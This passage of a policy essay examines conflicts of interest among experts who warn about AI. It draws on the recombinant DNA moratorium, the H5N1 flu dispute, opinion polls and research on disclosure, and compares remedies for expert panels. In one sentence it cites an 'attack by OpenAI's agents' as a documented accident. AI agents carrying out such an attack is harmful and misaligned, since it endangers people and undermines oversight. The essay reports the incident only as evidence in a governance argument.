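In May 2023 McCoy, Federspiel and other health professionals published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* in *BMJ Global Health*. The analysis describes three ways people could misuse today's narrower AI: to control and manipulate others, to make weapons more lethal and less human, and to make human labour increasingly obsolete. It also discusses AGI, and *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the group wants a moratorium on self-improving AGI.

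The authority of experts from other fields varies widely from claim to claim. Doctors, for example, are well placed to describe what unemployment does to health, but they need economists to estimate how much unemployment AI will cause. They can also describe what weapons do to people, as they have done effectively in campaigns against nuclear arms. They depend almost entirely on computer scientists for claims about self-improving AGI.

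Even their medical example may show a fault in a sensor rather than in AI. According to The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023), they say that an AI-driven pulse oximeter, a device that clips on to a finger, overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so doctors undertreated them. The harm is real, and doctors were the right people to find it, but ordinary pulse oximeters make the same mistake because skin pigment affects the light they measure.

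The article is stronger when read as a conditional argument. If computer scientists think that AGI could cause a catastrophe, public-health practice supports acting before there is complete proof. McCoy and colleagues know from medicine how regulators test a drug before people can buy it, and few AI researchers have that experience.

### What outsiders might gain

Outside experts also have interests, and many of these favour restriction. Actors, writers and musicians compete with AI systems trained on their work, and stricter rules could bring them licence fees or protect their jobs. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the superintelligence statement soon after expressing concerns about Meta's AI products, according to Fortune (2025), and his comment on the statement complained about "slop junkies" and advertising. However, a ban on superintelligence would do little for an actor's income,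 because it would leave today's image and video generators running.

Outsiders' interests also differ. The musician will.i.am, another signatory, has founded an AI company. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily hurt a firm that builds applications on existing models, and could even spare it some competition.

Institutions such as churches and medical associations also want influence, and they gain it by helping to write the rules for AI. BMJ Group (2023) says in its press release that the analysis by McCoy and colleagues had no declared funding, and quotes them on the "key role" of health professionals in sounding the alarm. Several of the co-authors belong to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns for disarmament. Their membership may explain why they write about AI weapons, and it may also make them readier to see a new technology as a threat.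 A disclosure form that asks only about funding wouldn't reveal that membership.

Scholars have theories to defend as well. Acemoglu has argued for years that companies automate too much, and Cochrane has criticised regulation for at least as long. Each would find it awkward if AI proved him wrong. A panel of outsiders with interests like these wouldn't be neutral. It would probably favour restriction for some of the same reasons that AI engineers would oppose it.

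### The recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, called him in 1971 to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

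Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to copy foreign genes inside bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and a small group of colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science*. They asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join animal virus genes to bacterial DNA. As far as anyone knows, all laboratories complied, although no law required it.

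The signatories were ahead of their competitors and a pause would delay their work, so people had good reason to think them sincere. But some also stood to gain if a short pause and reassuring rules led the public to accept the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

In February 1975 Berg and others held a conference at Asilomar, in California, to decide what should replace the pause. Most attendees were molecular biologists. They agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments and to resume most others with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Watson now wanted to drop the restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that guidelines would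 harden into law.

Outside experts seem to have helped change minds there. Lawyers told the biologists that they and their universities could be sued if someone fell ill. According to accounts of the meeting, this made many of the biologists more willing to accept rules. The lawyers were speaking about liability, so they didn't need expertise in gene splicing.

Critics objected that the biologists had kept control of the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared the organisers to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, though many members of the public cared about both. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, but it funded much of the research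 it was regulating, and its guidelines didn't bind private companies.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a different method. When Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments in 1976, the city council held public hearings, halted the work and appointed a board of residents who weren't biologists in the field. The board listened to scientists on both sides for months and questioned them in detail. Early in 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead, with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. Most members had no stake in the research and knew little about it at the start. They made up for their lack of knowledge by hearing rival experts answer each other, which is the first kind of evidence on Goldman's list.

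The biologists were sincere and gave something up by issuing their warning, but they probably exaggerated the danger. Molecular biologists weren't experts on epidemics. When specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, they concluded that inserting DNA into the weakened laboratory bacterium couldn't turn it into an epidemic germ. Scientists cited this finding when they lobbied against bills in Congress that would have put the research under federal law. The bills failed, and from 1978 the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages. Watson said publicly that he regretted signing the letter.

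Legislators and the public believed the biologists when they warned of a danger outside their expertise, and mostly believed them again when they withdrew the warning. Scientists kept most of the control that their critics had wanted to share. The outcome was good, as far as anyone can tell, but people who used the same procedure for a more dangerous technology might be less lucky. Berg later pointed out that biologists in the 1970s mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas by then many worked for companies. Researchers at frontier AI developers are in much the same position as those later biologists, with much more money at stake.

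### The dispute over transmissible viruses

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed a large proportion of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done something similar with a hybrid virus. Both teams wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Other scientists feared that the virus might escape, or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon.

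That December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the researchers publish their results without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days, which they extended to about a year. They gave up some time, as the biologists of 1974 had, but unlike those biologists they paused after doing the experiments, and they said they did so to give themselves a chance to explain the benefits.

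Fouchier first told journalists that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous that anyone could make. Once publication was in doubt, he said that people had misunderstood him and stressed that the ferrets that caught it through the air hadn't died. Both statements could be accurate, but each suited him when he made it, because a dramatic result attracts attention and a mild one is easier to publish.

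At this stage the authorities mostly believed the people who had the most to lose from restrictions. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, many of them flu researchers, favoured publishing the full papers. The US board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared within a few months. The NIH, which had funded the research, defended its value throughout.

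In July 2014 a group of scientists and other specialists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to experiments that created new potential pandemic viruses until someone had made an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, was one of the organisers. The group suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Within weeks, supporters of the research had formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, and declared that laboratories could study dangerous viruses safely and that existing rules were adequate. Fouchier and Kawaoka were among its supporters.

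Members of Scientists for Science had much more to lose from a halt than most members of the Cambridge Working Group. Some would have lost grants and staff, and many had spent their careers on these viruses. Some members of the Cambridge group, though, studied other ways of preparing for pandemics and might have gained if funding shifted to their work. The Cambridge group's opponents said that people who didn't work with the viruses misjudged the safety of modern laboratories.

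Neither group had all the expertise needed to answer the question. Virologists knew best what the experiments might teach, specialists in laboratory safety knew how often people made mistakes, and epidemiologists could estimate how far an escaped virus would spread. The risk estimates that Lipsitch and Fouchier published differed by many orders of magnitude. A gap that large shows that the calculations did little to constrain either man's estimate, which is why a reader would want to know each man's interests as well as his method.

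The critics succeeded mainly because of evidence that anyone could understand. In the summer of 2014, the US government revealed that staff at its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax, that another of the agency's laboratories had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and that forgotten vials of smallpox had been found in an NIH storeroom. That October, the White House cited such accidents when it paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily.

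The critics were effective because they worked in neighbouring fields. As microbiologists, epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists, they could understand the disputed papers but didn't depend on the disputed grants. Their closest equivalents in AI would be computer-security researchers, engineers who have worked on the safety of aircraft or nuclear plants, and academic computer scientists without company funding. Abdalla and Abdalla found that such academics are scarce. The events of 2014 also suggest that a documented accident, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents, will persuade a government sooner than another list of eminent signatories.

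The US government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of proposed experiments. In 2019 journalists learned that reviewers had approved flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier. The government wouldn't name the reviewers, so the public couldn't find out what interests the reviewers had.

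## Whom the public trusts, and whether disclosure or divestment helps

If the US government had named the reviewers of the flu experiments and listed their grants, the public would still have had to decide how to interpret the list. Readers of an AI warning have the same problem. Most Americans already distrust the people who run AI companies. Experiments on advice suggest that people who learn about an adviser's conflict of interest often can't correct for it.

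### Support for slowing AI and distrust of AI companies

Several polling organisations asked Americans about the speed of AI development in the weeks after Amodei's September essay. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), and Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran a third poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

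| Poll | When | What people were choosing between | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | Slowing AI development would be good, or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Four things US AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the present pace, 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

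El Balad, an Egyptian news site, gives the full set of answers to Quinnipiac's question, with 77 per cent in favour of slowing down or stopping AI development. The figure was 55 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the questions differed. Quinnipiac attached a reason to its options, which probably made them more attractive, whereas about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample were unsure or gave no answer. AP-NORC asked only for an opinion about speed, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to act. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 16 to 18 September had a larger sample of 2,051, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* sums up its result as a wish to slow development but not stop it.

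The same public has little trust in the executives who asked for a slowdown. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 3 per cent of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 per cent had some, 29 per cent had "not so much", and 45 per cent had none at all. Since 74 per cent had little or no trust in these leaders and 77 per cent wanted AI slowed or stopped, at least 51 per cent held both views.

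Distrust of a company is a good reason to want rules for it, so these people's views are consistent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Most people therefore seem to suspect the companies of carelessness more than of inventing dangers, the accusation Sacks and Burry make.

Many people also think the companies have mixed motives. In a poll from 13 to 15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Among respondents, 78 per cent said yes to "give themselves more power" and 71 per cent said yes to "make scientific and medical advancements", so at least about half must have said yes to both.

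People similarly distinguish between having rules and letting companies write them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of 1,690 adults favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. But 43 per cent thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they were mainly to protect the public. A legislator who supports a company's draft bill may therefore lose public support even if the bill is good.

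None of this shows what people think of Amodei in particular. "Leaders of AI companies" includes executives who want a slowdown and others who don't. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 51 per cent of respondents had heard of Claude, compared with 90 per cent for ChatGPT. Many people who told Quinnipiac that they distrusted these leaders may never have heard of Anthropic or considered its chief executive's motives.

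It's also doubtful that the executives' appeals created the support for slowing down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of people said they had followed the news of those appeals. But about a year before Amodei's essay, a survey of 2,000 adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute (2025) had found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so the true figure may have been lower, but the survey still shows that many people already wanted a pause. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it.

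Politicians are no better placed to lead on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but few people thought either party was better at handling it, and 67 per cent disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

### Trust in AI scientists

In work published in 2025, researchers connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that Americans had a more negative view of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was doubt about AI scientists' prudence, since many people thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were also less divided by party than views of climate scientists.

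AI scientists who issue warnings might therefore start at a disadvantage with the public, though acknowledging unintended consequences would at least address people's main complaint. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent expected valuable ones. A slim majority, 52.1 per cent, still supported industry funding for AI research. So most Americans don't seem to think that company money disqualifies a researcher, although they might want it disclosed.

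When pollsters ask who should make decisions about AI, people tend to choose those who seem both expert and independent. In a Future of Life Institute poll on who should determine how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release, while only 16 per cent thought each company should be allowed to make its own rules. The poll questions do not define "independent". The public might consider a professor with a Google grant independent, and most AI professors at the four universities in Abdalla and Abdalla's study had a similar tie.

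### An experiment on who delivers the warning

Polls can't show whether a warning persuades more people when it comes from someone with less to gain. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same warning from different speakers. The older persuasion experiments did something like this with criminals and politicians, but people may judge engineers differently.

In a suitable experiment, every participant would read the same short warning about AI and the same proposal, such as a two-year ban on training models above a stated size. Only the description of the speaker would differ. Five groups would each read a different description of him, as a chief executive with a large shareholding, an engineer with unvested shares, a former engineer who had given up his unvested shares, a professor with no company money, or a doctor. A sixth group would learn nothing about him. Participants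 would then say how likely they thought the danger was, how much they trusted the speaker and whether they supported the ban. The researchers should ask these questions separately, because the polls suggest that people can support a ban proposed by someone they distrust.

The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in support between two speakers. The total would be about 9,600 people, nearly eight times Quinnipiac's sample.

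A second version could have the same speakers say that AI is safe. If participants discounted the chief executive's reassurance heavily but not his warning, they would be treating the warning as a statement against interest, as an American court might. If they discounted both equally, their reaction would reflect a general dislike of executives.

A speaker may persuade people without deserving to. A third version could test whether disclosure helps people tell true claims from false ones. It could use claims with known answers, such as how an older model did on a safety test, and make half of them false. If people told about the speaker's shares believed fewer of the false claims and just as many of the true ones, disclosure would have improved their judgment. If they believed fewer of both, it would only have made them more suspicious.

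### How disclosure can backfire

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosure in 2005, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They showed people a jar of coins, only briefly and from a distance, and paid them for accurate estimates of the coins' value. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely.

Some advisers earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. Others earned more when the answer was high, and this was disclosed to one group of estimators but not to another.

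Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested higher values than those who gained from accurate ones. Their suggestions were higher still when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted this advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and their advisers better off.

A similar thing could happen in a hearing on AI. In this invented example, an engineer with shares in a frontier developer privately thinks that its next model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. If she hasn't disclosed her shares, she tells a legislator 8 per cent, and he believes her. If she has, she feels free to argue her company's side and says 5 per cent. The legislator adds two percentage points to allow for the shares and settles on 7 per cent. His correction is in the right direction but too small, so he ends up further from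 her real opinion than the 8 per cent he would have believed without the disclosure.

Cain and his colleagues offered two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners. They may also feel that listeners who believe them after a fair warning have only themselves to blame. Listeners need to know how large the bias is, but they learn from the disclosure only that there might be one. It's also hard to ignore a number once someone has suggested it.

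In debates about AI, listeners may not even know which way to adjust for a disclosed interest. An Anthropic shareholder might profit from licensing and lose from a cap on computing power. If she says only that she owns the shares, a legislator can't tell whether to discount her support for licensing or her criticism of the cap. Coxon's remaining OpenAI shares confuse people for a similar reason, since the limits he wants would probably make them worth less. Disclosure would be more useful if speakers said which proposals under discussion would raise the value of their holdings and which would lower it.

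### When disclosure works better

Disclosure seems to do more good when people can avoid the conflict. In experiments published in 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More advisers declined when they expected their clients to find out, apparently because they preferred to have nothing to declare. A professor who knew every committee would ask about consulting work might likewise refuse some of it. An engineer at a frontier developer can't easily refuse shares, because they are a large part of her pay.

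The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people sometimes trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to take his advice, because refusing would imply that they thought him dishonest. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A legislator who meets an executive over dinner is therefore probably more exposed to this pressure than someone who reads the executive's essay at home. A committee could reduce it by having its own staff circulate a list of witnesses' interests before a hearing.

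Medical studies of how experts react to disclosure have had mixed results. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave doctors descriptions of invented drug trials. The doctors could tell good methods from bad ones, but they had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies than in equally rigorous trials with public funding, so they may have discounted sound research. In a later trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues sent some reviewers the authors' declarations of interest along with the papers. Those reviewers gave much the same scores as reviewers who hadn't seen the declarations. They may have made no allowance for conflicts of interest, which is less worrying if they examined the methods closely enough that knowing the funding added nothing.

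### Disclosure in AI policy

Researchers who write about AI policy don't always declare their interests. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that evidence of risks should meet a high standard before governments commit to far-reaching policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that the article did not disclose five of the researchers' ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies that future AI rules might affect, namely World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl.

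In October 2024 the seventeen added a note to the article, acknowledging that several of them had affiliations besides the universities listed and stating that the piece reflected their personal views. Casper and colleagues reply that the conflicts are still undisclosed, and they are right, because the note doesn't identify who has other ties or which companies they are with. It may also be unfair to the other twelve, since readers can't tell them apart from the five. Calling the views personal also doesn't rule out a conflict, since people can sincerely hold a view they stand to gain from.

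Casper and colleagues go further when they call the ties "conveniently hidden". Most of these roles were public, and machine-learning researchers so rarely declare interests that the omission could be a matter of habit. Twelve people without such ties also signed the argument, and anyone can assess it without knowing who made it. But a legislator's assistant who accepted it because of who signed it could easily have believed that seventeen academics with nothing at stake were advising governments to wait for more evidence.

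Casper and colleagues also have an interest. They openly want governments to adopt rules that would produce more evidence about AI's risks, and such rules would give researchers like them more data to study. They compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and their interest is relevant to how readers should judge that comparison.

Even with a full declaration of interests, readers wouldn't know what a company had decided not to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists inside technology companies usually work under confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish.

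They also give an example of how choices of method can favour a company. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance if there were no real effect. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, they counted results with a p-value below 0.1. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated with outside researchers, used stricter tests. One found that people who stayed off the platform were 2.6 per cent less likely to vote for Trump. The p-value was 0.015 but rose to 0.076 after a correction, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Both figures are below the 0.1 threshold used for benefits. Such corrections are normal when a study looks at many outcomes, so the decision may have been proper. But a reader who knew only that Meta was involved would not know that the standards differed.

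### Rules for expert panels

Governments rely on several expert panels for advice on AI, and these panels handle conflicts of interest differently. The European Union has the strictest approach. Its AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, and to each publish a declaration of interests. The Act gives companies seats on an advisory forum, so they can explain their problems to officials without joining the scientific panel.

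The United Nations relies more on disclosure. When the General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, it required members to serve in a personal capacity and to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. It also limited how many members could share a nationality or an affiliation, which prevents any one company from dominating the panel but still allows company employees to serve.

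The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, limits companies' influence in another way. Governments and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. Companies comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what goes into it, so they can draw on some of the companies' knowledge without giving the companies control.

A rule about money would hardly affect Bengio, whose main stake is his public warnings. The UN's broader rule, which covers "professional" and "personal" interests, could include that stake. But a panel that excluded everyone who had taken a public position on AI risk would lose most of the people who had thought about it. It would do better to include some members who have taken the opposite position to Bengio's.

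### Comparing the remedies

A government that wants expert advice on AI can ask experts to disclose their interests, or it can require more than disclosure. Under *recusal*, an expert stays out of decisions that affect her own interests. Under *divestment*, she sells the shares that create the conflict. In a *blind trust*, someone else manages her investments without telling her what they are. A *mixed panel* includes people whose interests conflict.

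| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Listeners' ignorance of the interest | The interest, and uncertainty about how much to discount | Little, except people who want to keep their finances private |
| Recusal | The expert's vote on questions that affect her | Her influence on colleagues before and after the vote | Her judgment on those questions, which may be the ones she knows best |
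| Divestment | Any gain or loss from the shares | Career hopes, friendships and past statements | People who can't or won't sell |
| Blind trust | Knowledge of what she owns, once the trustee has replaced the original shares | The same as divestment, and a general stake in the stock market | Less than divestment, if she can transfer the shares |
| Mixed panel | Some of the bias in the group's conclusion | Each member's own bias | Little, if the panel has enough places |

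Recusal works well for narrow interests. A professor who advises a chip company can stay out of a vote on chip exports and still help decide how to test models for dangerous biological knowledge. Recusal works badly for an employee of a frontier developer, because almost any restriction would affect the value of her shares, so she would have to stay out of nearly every decision.

Divestment removes more of the conflict of interest than disclosure does, but it may improve judgment less than people expect. In Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments, agents paid a flat fee still favoured their own side. An engineer who sold her shares and kept her job would still work with people who believed in the company, and one who left might hope to go back. Some people, such as Andrew Ho with his OpenAI shares, couldn't sell even if they wanted to.

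The same difficulty affects blind trusts. A politician who hands a varied portfolio to a trustee can lose track of what she owns. But if an engineer puts $5 million of OpenAI shares into a trust and the trustee can't sell them, she still knows exactly what she owns, and the trust isn't blind until the trustee sells.

Mixed panels keep the most knowledge, but the result depends on who sits on them and how they reach a conclusion. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent, and a panel has six members from AI companies who each estimate it at 6 per cent and three campaigners who each estimate it at 14. Their average is about 8.7 per cent, which is fairly close. But if the panel votes on whether the risk exceeds 7 per cent, the six outvote the three and the panel wrongly concludes that it does not. With equal numbers from each side, the average would be exactly right and the vote would be tied. In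 practice, nobody knows the true risk or the size of each side's bias, so whoever appoints the members has a lot of power over the answer.

Governments can avoid some of these losses by separating evidence from decisions. People with shares could give evidence, answer critics' questions and correct technical mistakes, while people without shares write the conclusions and vote. The EU's two bodies follow a version of this arrangement, as did the residents' board in Cambridge in 1976. The people who decide would need their own technical staff, or they would have to take the companies' word for anything that outsiders can't check. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the knowledge that outsiders lack, if the companies didn't choose them.

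Banning shareholdings would make recruitment expensive, because experienced researchers at frontier developers would have to give up far more than most public salaries could replace. Those who accepted would probably be more worried about AI than those who refused, so a rule meant to remove a bias against restriction could produce a staff that tended to favour it. A government could reduce this effect by paying more and by recruiting engineers from universities and from industries such as aviation, who would have less to give up.
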